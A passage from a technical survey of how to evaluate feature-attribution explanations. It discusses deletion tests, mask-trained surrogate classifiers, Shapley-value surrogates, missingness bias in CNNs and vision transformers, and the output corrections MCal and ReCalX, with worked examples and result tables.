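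Grad-CAM is a better check because it depends on how a network computes its output. It weights the channels in a late layer by how strongly the output responds to them, so the maps would probably change if mask training made the network rely on the animal instead of the background. But they might miss a network that still relies on the background whenever it is visible and uses the animal only when the background is missing. On intact pictures, that network's output would not respond to the channels for the animal, and its maps could be identical to those of the network trained without masks. An average over many pictures can also hide a large change in a few of them.

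The channels show which patterns a network can detect, but not how much each pattern contributes to the prediction. The original husky classifier might already have a channel that responds to huskies, perhaps left over from earlier training, but give it no weight. Fine-tuning could change that weight without changing which pictures activate the channel.

Comparing against the difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 also sets a lenient standard. The two have different designs and never shared any weights, so either one will almost always resemble its own fine-tuned copy more than it resembles the other. A stricter comparison would use two copies of ResNet-50 fine-tuned for equally long, one on masked images and one on intact images. That would show how much of the 0.049 is due to the masks.

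These checks rule out a wholesale change in the network. To find out whether the retrained copy has learned a backup cue, researchers would have to compare it with the original on pictures where the evidence is missing or contradictory, such as a husky pasted onto grass.

### Matching the original's outputs

A surrogate doesn't have to learn from the labels. Researchers can also train it to predict, from a masked input, what the original classifier outputs for the intact one. This idea comes from work on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among players in a team that became a popular attribution method. The players are the features. If $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the features in $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

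$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in output when feature $i$ becomes visible, over all orders in which the features could appear. With the outputs in the husky table, the original classifier's Shapley values are 0.5 for the background and 0 for the animal, while the mask-trained classifier's are both 0.25.

The calculation needs an output for every subset of features, so it runs into the same problem as a deletion test. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train a surrogate $g$ on randomly masked inputs to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original's:

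$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_S\,\big|f(X) - g(X_S)\big|^2$$

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) fine-tune a copy of an image classifier in a similar way. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,g(X_S)\big)$ instead of the squared difference and block attention to the missing patches. Neither loss uses labels, so anyone with suitable inputs and access to the original classifier's outputs could train such a surrogate.

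To find the best surrogate, fix the set $S$ and the visible values $x_S$. The surrogate must give the same output $g$ for every input that looks like this, while the original's output $f(X)$ varies with the hidden features. For each class, the expected squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g)^2 \mid x_S\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid x_S\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S] - g\big)^2$$

The surrogate has no influence on the variance. The second term is zero when

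$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$$

so the best surrogate outputs the original's average output over all the inputs that share the visible features. The divergence leads to the same answer, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(X)\,\|\,g) \mid x_S\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]\,\|\,g\big) + \text{constant}$$

As with training on labels, this assumes that the draw of $S$ ignores the input.

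Averaging the original's outputs preserves mistakes that a surrogate trained on labels would correct. Suppose a classifier rates every review that mentions Iran as negative, although half of them are positive. If "Iran" is the only visible word, a surrogate trained on labels outputs 0.5, but one trained on the original's outputs predicts negative. If the original's output $f(x)$ equals the true $p(y \mid x)$, both kinds of training lead to the same surrogate, because averaging $p(y \mid x)$ over the hidden features gives $p(y \mid x_S)$.

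Matching outputs also helps when the background agrees with the class only 99 per cent of the time. The table shows how much the probability of "husky" falls for a husky on snow.

| Deleted | Original | Surrogate trained on labels | Surrogate trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| background | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| animal | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The surrogate trained on labels ranks the animal first, because the animal predicts the class better. The surrogate trained on the original classifier's outputs correctly ranks the background first. When only the animal is visible, its predictions account for the roughly 1 per cent of huskies that are not on snow, which the original would classify as wolves. But it understates the original's loss from deleting the background by a factor of 50.

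A real surrogate might not get even the order right, because a difference of 0.01 is small compared with ordinary training error. On data about drug use with ten yes-or-no features, Frye and colleagues calculated that the lowest possible loss was 0.0436, and their surrogate reached 0.0441. Filling in missing features with values from random other people gave a much worse loss of 0.0634. By the formula for the expected loss, the surrogate's gap of 0.0005 from the lowest possible loss is the mean squared distance between its output and the ideal output. A typical error is therefore about 0.02, twice the difference that the test would need to detect.

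### Why the counterexample survives

If the background and the animal always go together in the data, training the surrogate to match the original's outputs doesn't help. When the background is missing and a husky is visible, the surrogate should output the original's average output over all pictures of huskies. Every husky in the data stands on snow, so the original outputs 1 for all of them, and the average is 1. Deleting the background therefore doesn't lower the surrogate's output, just as when the surrogate learned from labels.

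The surrogate's target, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S]$, depends on $f$ only through its outputs on inputs that occur in the data. Suppose one classifier uses only the background, another uses only the animal, and a third uses both. If they agree on every real picture, they have the same ideal surrogate, so any given attribution gets the same deletion score for all three. More training data, a larger surrogate or a better loss won't change this.

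Frye and colleagues state this property and count it as an advantage. They compare it with the common practice of replacing missing features with values from other inputs, which they call "off-manifold" because the resulting combinations may not resemble anything in the data. To show the danger of this practice, they trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when the person's recorded sex was switched. The new network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was zero. When they instead averaged over realistic values of the missing features, the explanations of the two networks were similar.

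Frye and colleagues consider the zero for sex misleading, because the two networks treat people in almost the same way and therefore have the same bias. Removing the direct dependence on sex achieves little, since other features can stand in for it. This is a good argument for an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions are related to sex. But the second network's output hardly changes if sex is switched and everything else stays the same, so zero is about right as a measure of the network's reliance on that input. Frye and colleagues say their own values reflect dependence on "the information content of each feature" and not on the feature itself.

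Their experiment on drug use shows how close this comes to describing the data. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a new forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much each feature added to accuracy. The fixed forest's Shapley values agreed with the values from retraining. The theory predicts this agreement for a good classifier, but retraining measures which features are informative, not which ones a particular classifier uses.

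Filling in values from other inputs does reveal the original husky classifier's reliance on snow. If the tester puts huskies on backgrounds from random pictures, half of them end up without snow, and the average output falls to 0.5. But a husky in a forest never occurs in the data, and Frye and colleagues mainly object that a model's behaviour on such inputs is uncontrolled. They demonstrate the problem with artificial data in which 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of the data, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A detector found all the outliers, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Explanations based on random replacements failed to do so in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds at the highest noise level, because mixing readings of 0 with readings of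 1 creates new outliers, which triggered the detector. Explanations based on realistic replacements made far fewer errors.

The inputs that could show whether the classifier relies on the background or the animal are therefore the same kind that can produce false results. An ideal surrogate avoids these false results by averaging only over realistic inputs, so it cannot show which of two perfectly redundant features the original classifier relies on.

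### Does it matter which surrogate is used?

Covert and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on ImageNette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They deleted patches in order of importance and measured accuracy with a classifier fine-tuned to match the original's outputs. They then repeated the test with an evaluator trained directly on masked images, similar to EVAL-X. They say the fine-tuned classifier gives the original's "best-effort prediction", while the evaluator is "disconnected from the original model".

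Their own attribution method, which uses a network to estimate Shapley values, did best in both tests. This agreement is reassuring about the ranking, at least for the top place, but the theory also predicts it. ImageNette is an easy dataset, and the closer a classifier's outputs are to the true class probabilities, the closer the two surrogates will be. Their agreement cannot show that either surrogate responds to deletion as the original classifier does.

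After ROAR-style retraining, several other methods did better than Covert and colleagues' method when the most important patches were deleted. The researchers suspect that the positions of the missing patches leaked information about the class. When they retrained without the part of the network that records each patch's position, their method again reduced accuracy fastest when few patches were deleted.

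Their method also has an advantage in the first test. The network that estimates Shapley values was trained on the outputs of the same fine-tuned classifier that the test used to score it. If that classifier had a backup that the original lacked, the Shapley values would reflect the backup and score higher on the test as a result.

Covert and colleagues also measured when fine-tuning becomes necessary. When fewer than a quarter of the patches were removed at random, most removal methods had little effect on the original network's predictions. Beyond that, the predictions of networks without fine-tuning increasingly diverged from those they made for the full images. The original network may therefore be a reasonable choice for deletion tests that remove only a few patches, at least for vision transformers like theirs.

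### Training only on unimportant gaps

Random masks create backups because they sometimes remove the features that a classifier relies on. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) use more selective masks. They train the classifier to ignore the removal of distractors, which are features that carry no information about the class, such as the sky behind a camel, but not the removal of the camel itself. They argue that training on many random masks leads to low accuracy, although the losses in most of the experiments on mask-trained classifiers were small.

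Nobody knows in advance which pixels are distractors, so their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), alternates between finding them and adapting the classifier. It starts with an exact copy of the original and repeats two steps:

1. For each picture, find a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the copy's output almost the same when other values replace the rest.
2. Adjust the copy's weights so that its outputs for the full and masked pictures move closer together, while also keeping it close to the original.

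The result is a modified classifier and a set of important pixels for each picture. Bhalla and colleagues report that the modified classifiers closely approximate the originals, and that the explanations match approximate ground truths built into some of the datasets. The modified classifier must produce similar outputs to the original to stand in for it, but the husky example shows that this isn't enough.

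Their definition of a correct explanation is also based on the data. The "signal" is the smallest set of features that predicts the class as well as the whole input does and leaves no information about the class in the remaining features. Sand behind a camel belongs to the signal if it predicts camels. In the husky data, the signal has to include both the background and the animal, because both carry information about the class. An explanation that named both would be correct by this definition, even for a classifier that used only one.

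Bhalla and colleagues prove that their kind of explanation recovers the signal for an optimal classifier that is suitably robust to erasure, but only if the signal is "non-redundant", meaning that the smallest set that satisfies both conditions is also the smallest that satisfies the first alone. The husky data violates this assumption, since either the background or the animal alone is enough to predict the class, but the signal contains both. They also argue that an optimal classifier is sensitive to all the informative features. This is false when features are redundant, since the original husky classifier is always right but ignores the animal.

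DiET will probably create fewer backups than random masking. If step 1 finds that the snow is enough, step 2 keeps the snow visible, so the copy doesn't need to learn about the animal. But a small set of pixels showing the animal would work equally well once the copy had adapted to it, and the training objective doesn't favour the feature that the original used. Starting from the original's weights makes a solution that uses that feature more likely but doesn't guarantee it. DiET's masks also depend on the content of each picture, so unlike random masks, they could reveal its class.

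### Deploying the mask-trained classifier

These problems do not arise if the mask-trained classifier is the one people use, because there is then no other model whose reliance the test could hide. If the classifier can recognise huskies from either the background or the animal, deleting the background makes no difference to it, and a comprehensiveness of zero describes it correctly. However, this result applies only to missing backgrounds. It does not show how the classifier will respond to a husky on grass, where the visible background points to the wrong class.

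This solution requires more of the developer than of the tester. Before the final version of the classifier exists, the developer has to plan to check it with deletion tests and choose a removal operator. The recipe of Madsen and colleagues also requires somewhat longer training and a model that supports a MASK token. Afterwards, someone must check that the masks from each attribution method are not out-of-distribution for the classifier.

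The developer must also accept any loss in accuracy, though this is usually small. Fine-tuning on intact inputs after deployment could undo what the classifier has learned about masks, so each update would probably need masked inputs too, followed by new checks.

Hesse and colleagues say that their fine-tuned copies are about as suitable for practical use as the originals, so someone who runs a ResNet-50 could replace it with its copy. The deployed network would then be the one tested, and the similarity checks would be unnecessary for explaining its future predictions.

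Replacing the original classifier with the retrained one doesn't help explain predictions that the original has already made. If a bank's classifier rejected a loan application last year, the applicant needs to know what that classifier relied on. A researcher who wants to find out whether standard training produces classifiers that depend on shortcuts also needs to study the original, because random-mask training might remove that dependence. Covert and colleagues point out that training with masks from the start is the more direct solution, but that it cannot be used to explain models that other people have trained without them.

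## Can the original classifier be kept and its outputs corrected?

A tester who has to explain a classifier without retraining it can either look for a removal operator that the classifier already handles well or correct the classifier's poor outputs on masked inputs afterwards.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) define missingness bias as a shift in predictions caused by the appearance of the removed features. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, blacked out more and more squares, and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions.

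When a random half of the squares were black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network seems to have been classifying the mask. Lost information doesn't explain this well, because ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so a classifier with too little evidence should not favor crosswords.

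The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the predicted classes were largely unrelated to the original ones. Average or random colours worked no better than black. Blurring the squares caused less bias, but people could still roughly make out what a fully blurred picture showed, so blurring doesn't remove much information. VGG-16 and two other convolutional networks behaved the same way.

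The bias also made the deletion test uninformative. Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with four rankings: LIME's explanation of that network, LIME's explanation of a copy trained from another seed, LIME's explanation of a different kind of network, and a random order. Deleting squares in any of these orders changed the predictions at about the same rate. LIME was also sensitive to the filler colour. When they repeated it with eight colours, the top-ranked squares agreed hardly more than random lists would.

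Training the ResNet on pictures with a random half of their squares removed fixed the deletion test. On the retrained network, LIME's explanation of that network ranked first. This is good evidence that the training helps a deletion test tell explanations apart, but the top-ranked explanation described the retrained network, not the original.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A convolutional network slides filters over the whole picture, so deleted squares have to be filled with something. A vision transformer instead turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that records the square's content and position. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can drop the tokens of the deleted squares while the others keep their positions. Blocking attention to deleted words does the same for text.

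Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a transformer slightly smaller than ResNet-50. The transformer kept its original prediction for most pictures even when large parts were missing, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. In the deletion test, LIME's explanation of the transformer itself scored best of the four rankings, and LIME's explanation of the copy with a different seed came second.

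They also retrained the transformer with half of its patches dropped, and its predictions changed about as often as before. They conclude that transformers don't need retraining for these tests. But they counted changes in the predicted class, and most deletion scores use probabilities. A transformer trained only on complete images could still predict the right class but be far too confident.

Dropping the tokens explains only part of ViT-S's advantage over the ResNet. ViT-S also showed much less bias when both models received black squares, though dropping the squares reduced its bias further. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) cites findings that vision transformers keep up to 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with 80 per cent of the picture blacked out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) adopted token dropping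 for this reason, and gives examples of partly masked pictures that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

A bad filler can still affect a transformer, though. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) scored attribution methods on one transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They deleted patches in order of importance, 5 per cent at a time, and measured the area under the confidence curve, so a lower score is better. Their "black" and "white" fillers were 10 standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any test scan.

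| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's minimum intensity | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

The best method beat a random order by 0.009 with the black filler, by 0.153 when the filler was the scan's own minimum intensity, and by 0.176 with blocked attention. So most of the problem came from extreme filler values, and a tester who can't block attention may do nearly as well with a milder filler.

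Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the operator, but their figures only partly support this. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places under all four operators. Their order changes, but their confidence intervals overlap every time. The operator mainly changed whether the test could distinguish any method from a random order. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, so a more accurate one might give different results.

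### MCal: a linear correction

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, keep the classifier and the removal operator unchanged and correct the classifier's outputs. They suspect that missingness bias is often superficial, meaning that the network still represents the right evidence and only its final scores have shifted.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs:

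$$\text{bias} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{class frequencies, masked}\,\|\,\text{class frequencies, intact}\big)$$

If a two-class classifier predicts "healthy" for half of the intact scans and 74 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.12. The bias rises to 0.37 if it predicts "healthy" for 90 per cent of the masked scans.

Their method, MCal, takes the logits $z$ (the raw scores for each class) that the frozen classifier gives to a masked input and replaces them with

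$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a list of numbers, one per class. To fit them, they collect pairs of an intact input $x$ and a masked copy $x'$, and minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected output for $x'$ and the class $c(x)$ that the classifier itself predicts for $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[-\log \mathrm{softmax}(W f(x') + b)_{c(x)}\big]$$

Here $f$ gives logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The fit needs no labels, and it preserves the classifier's mistakes because the target is the classifier's own prediction.

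Suppose a scan shows a tumour, and the patches that remain after masking should give log-odds of 1.5 in favour of "tumour". The appearance of the gaps lowers the log-odds by 2, so the classifier outputs −0.5, a probability of 0.38, and predicts "healthy". If masking lowers the log-odds by 2 for every scan, $b$ can add the 2 back, which raises the probability of a tumour in this scan to 0.82.

The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so any minimum the fitting finds is a global minimum. This gives the best linear correction for the training pairs, though a linear correction may not be good enough. For $m$ classes there are $m^2 + m$ numbers to fit, which is 20 for four classes and about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To avoid overfitting with many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights or using a diagonal matrix. They also recommend fitting a separate correction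 for each share of features removed, because the bias varies with that share.

### MCal compared with retraining

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. For the three image datasets (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), they blacked out patches and used a vision transformer as the classifier. For the two datasets of exam questions, they replaced deleted words with the string UNKWORDS and used Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the three tables of measurements, they replaced deleted values with the average and used XGBoost, a classifier made of decision trees.

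They compared MCal with random-mask training and with each model's built-in way of ignoring features (blocked attention for the two transformers and native support for missing values in XGBoost). The table shows the remaining bias.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Built-in removal | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
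| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (cell measurements) | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining has the lowest on brain scans. In the timed runs, each correction took at most five seconds to fit. The corrections did not harm accuracy, even on intact inputs.

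The comparison favours MCal in two ways. First, MCal uses a separate correction for each share of removed features, while the retrained model is a single network trained with each feature masked with probability 1/2, so few of its training inputs had close to 10 or 90 per cent of their features missing. With one correction for all shares, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Second, the fine-tuning of Llama may not have worked well, since it barely changed the model's bias and made it slightly worse on MedQA. In longer runs on the tabular data, neither method was consistently better.

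The measure also has a weakness because it is based only on totals. If scans are completely black, a sensible classifier always predicts the most common class and gets a bad score, while one that assigned diagnoses at random in the right proportions would get a perfect zero. Some movement towards "healthy" is also reasonable whenever the mask hides the tumour. This could be one reason why blocking attention helped so little on the medical images after helping so much on ImageNet. It isn't the only reason, because the brain-scan classifier still drifted towards "healthy" when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

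The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, the correction improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations. But MCal fits the output for a masked scan to the prediction for the intact one, so it should improve sufficiency for almost any ranking. Comprehensiveness also fell. Sridhar and colleagues, who call this measure sensitivity, count the fall as a gain in robustness, whereas DeYoung and colleagues would count it as a worse score. If the correction pulls every masked output towards the original prediction, one would expect both changes whether or not the explanations got better.

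### ReCalX: correcting only the confidence

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, make a smaller correction, which improves only the classifier's calibration: its predictions at a probability of 0.7 should be right about 70 per cent of the time. The standard repair for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$:

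$$f_T(x)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers normally fit the temperature $T$ on intact inputs. ReCalX, a method by Decker and colleagues, sorts masked inputs into bins by the share of features removed and fits a separate $T$ to the true labels in each bin. Each fit uses 2,000 masked copies of 200 validation inputs.

Suppose a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.98 on an intact picture and 0.95 after the tester deletes the top-ranked features, so comprehensiveness is 0.03. If its predictions at 0.95 on such masked pictures are right only 70 per cent of the time, ReCalX will set a temperature of about 3.5, which lowers the 0.95 to 0.70. Comprehensiveness then rises to 0.28, assuming that the 0.98 was already calibrated.

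The table gives the calibration error of ImageNet classifiers at the worst masking level, with zero as the filler. The error is the KL divergence between the true class frequencies and the classifier's probabilities.

| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature, fitted on intact pictures | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
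| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

The ordinary correction made the vision transformer worse, so good calibration on intact pictures doesn't carry over to masked ones.

Decker and colleagues also prove why this matters for explanations. They define the predictive power of a set of features $S$ as the fall in average cross-entropy when the classifier sees $S$ instead of nothing, and show that it equals

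$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_Y\,\|\,f_\emptyset\big) + I(f_S; Y) - \text{calibration error of } f_S$$

The first term is zero if the classifier outputs the class frequencies $P_Y$ when the whole input is masked. The second is the information that its output for $S$ carries about the class $Y$. The third is the penalty for giving that information with the wrong confidence.

In the earlier example with two equally common classes, feature A indicates the right class 90 per cent of the time and feature B 80 per cent. Suppose a classifier given only A assigns the class A indicates a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9, but given only B correctly assigns the class B indicates a probability of 0.8.

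| Visible feature | Information | Apparent power | Apparent power after ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.368 | 0.142 | 0.189 |
| B | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.170 |

Before the correction, B looks more useful than A. ReCalX uses the same temperature for all masks of the same size, and both of these remove half of the features, so the best compromise is about 0.71. This ranks A first again, but its lead is much too small, because A alone needed a far lower temperature and B needed no change. MCal can distinguish masks of the same size only through the logits they produce.

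The proof concerns averages over a dataset. For single explanations, Decker and colleagues give an upper limit on the mean squared difference between the actual attribution and the one that perfect calibration would produce. With probability $1-\delta$, the difference is at most twice the worst calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. At 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference is never more than 4, and the limit adds no guarantee for them.

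The experiments are more useful. After ReCalX, attributions from LIME and two other methods changed less under tiny changes to the picture, for all four image classifiers and both fillers. When the researchers removed the top three features from an electricity dataset and retrained, as in ROAR, the loss rose by 33 per cent with the corrected ranking and by 24 per cent with the original one. The correction therefore found more informative features, but not necessarily the ones the original classifier used. The team's earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), has the same limit. Its corrected explanations matched human perception and the location of objects more closely, but if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, an explanation that moves from the snow to the dog has become less accurate.

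### What a correction can learn, and what it can't repair

The main argument for correcting instead of retraining is theoretical, and none of these experiments tests it directly. A retrained husky classifier can learn to use the animal when the background is masked. But if the original classifier gives huskies and wolves identical logits once the background is masked, a correction that receives only those logits must also give both animals the same output. Deleting the background then still lowers the probability of "husky" from 1 to 0.5, which correctly shows that the classifier relied on the background.

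This protection works only if the logits carry no information about the animal. Suppose that, with the background masked, the log-odds of "husky" are 0.1 for huskies and −0.1 for wolves. The original classifier then gives a husky a probability of 0.52, so it hardly uses the animal. But the sign is always right, so fitting the correction will magnify the log-odds. Multiplied by 50, they become 5 and the probability becomes 0.993, and deleting the background again seems to lower the probability very little. ReCalX can do this with a temperature of 0.02. MCal has more scope to do it, because its matrix can also use the logits of other classes, some of which may respond to the animal. In practice, a single correction has to work for many different pictures, which should limit such extremes.

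However, a correction can't restore information that the network lost before producing its logits. No function of $f_S$ can carry more information about the class than $f_S$ does, so a correction can't increase the second term in Decker and colleagues' formula. Zheng and colleagues' ResNet lost 31 points of accuracy with a tenth of the pixels missing, while its fine-tuned copy lost almost none, and much of that loss may be impossible to recover by correction. ReCalX would recover none of it, because temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability. It couldn't correct the tumour example either, because log-odds of −0.5 stay negative at any temperature. MCal could recover some of the ResNet's loss if the missing pixels shift the outputs for all pictures in a similar way, but not if they change the outputs differently for each picture.

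*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example of such a disturbance inside a network. It examines a transformer for chest X-rays in which one attention head concentrates on annotations in the corner of the image. Covering the annotation with a uniform grey patch raised attention to the lungs nearly eightfold, but it also raised attention to the corner, because the head attended to the patch itself. When the researchers filled the area with realistic tissue instead, attention to the corner fell in 158 of 200 images. Correcting the logits would not stop the head from attending to the grey patch, but it might still repair the prediction if enough evidence from the lungs reaches the output.

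Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some types of model. Their image experiments used only a vision transformer, so they don't show how well MCal works on convolutional networks, where Jain and colleagues found the worst bias. For those networks, deleting fewer features, as R-Fidelity does, may be safer than deleting many and correcting the result.

A tester could check how much error remains after a correction by comparing the accuracy of the corrected classifier and a mask-trained copy on masked inputs. If the two accuracies are close, the original's logits probably contain most of the usable evidence. A large gap would be harder to interpret, since the copy may have learned to use other features when the usual ones are masked.
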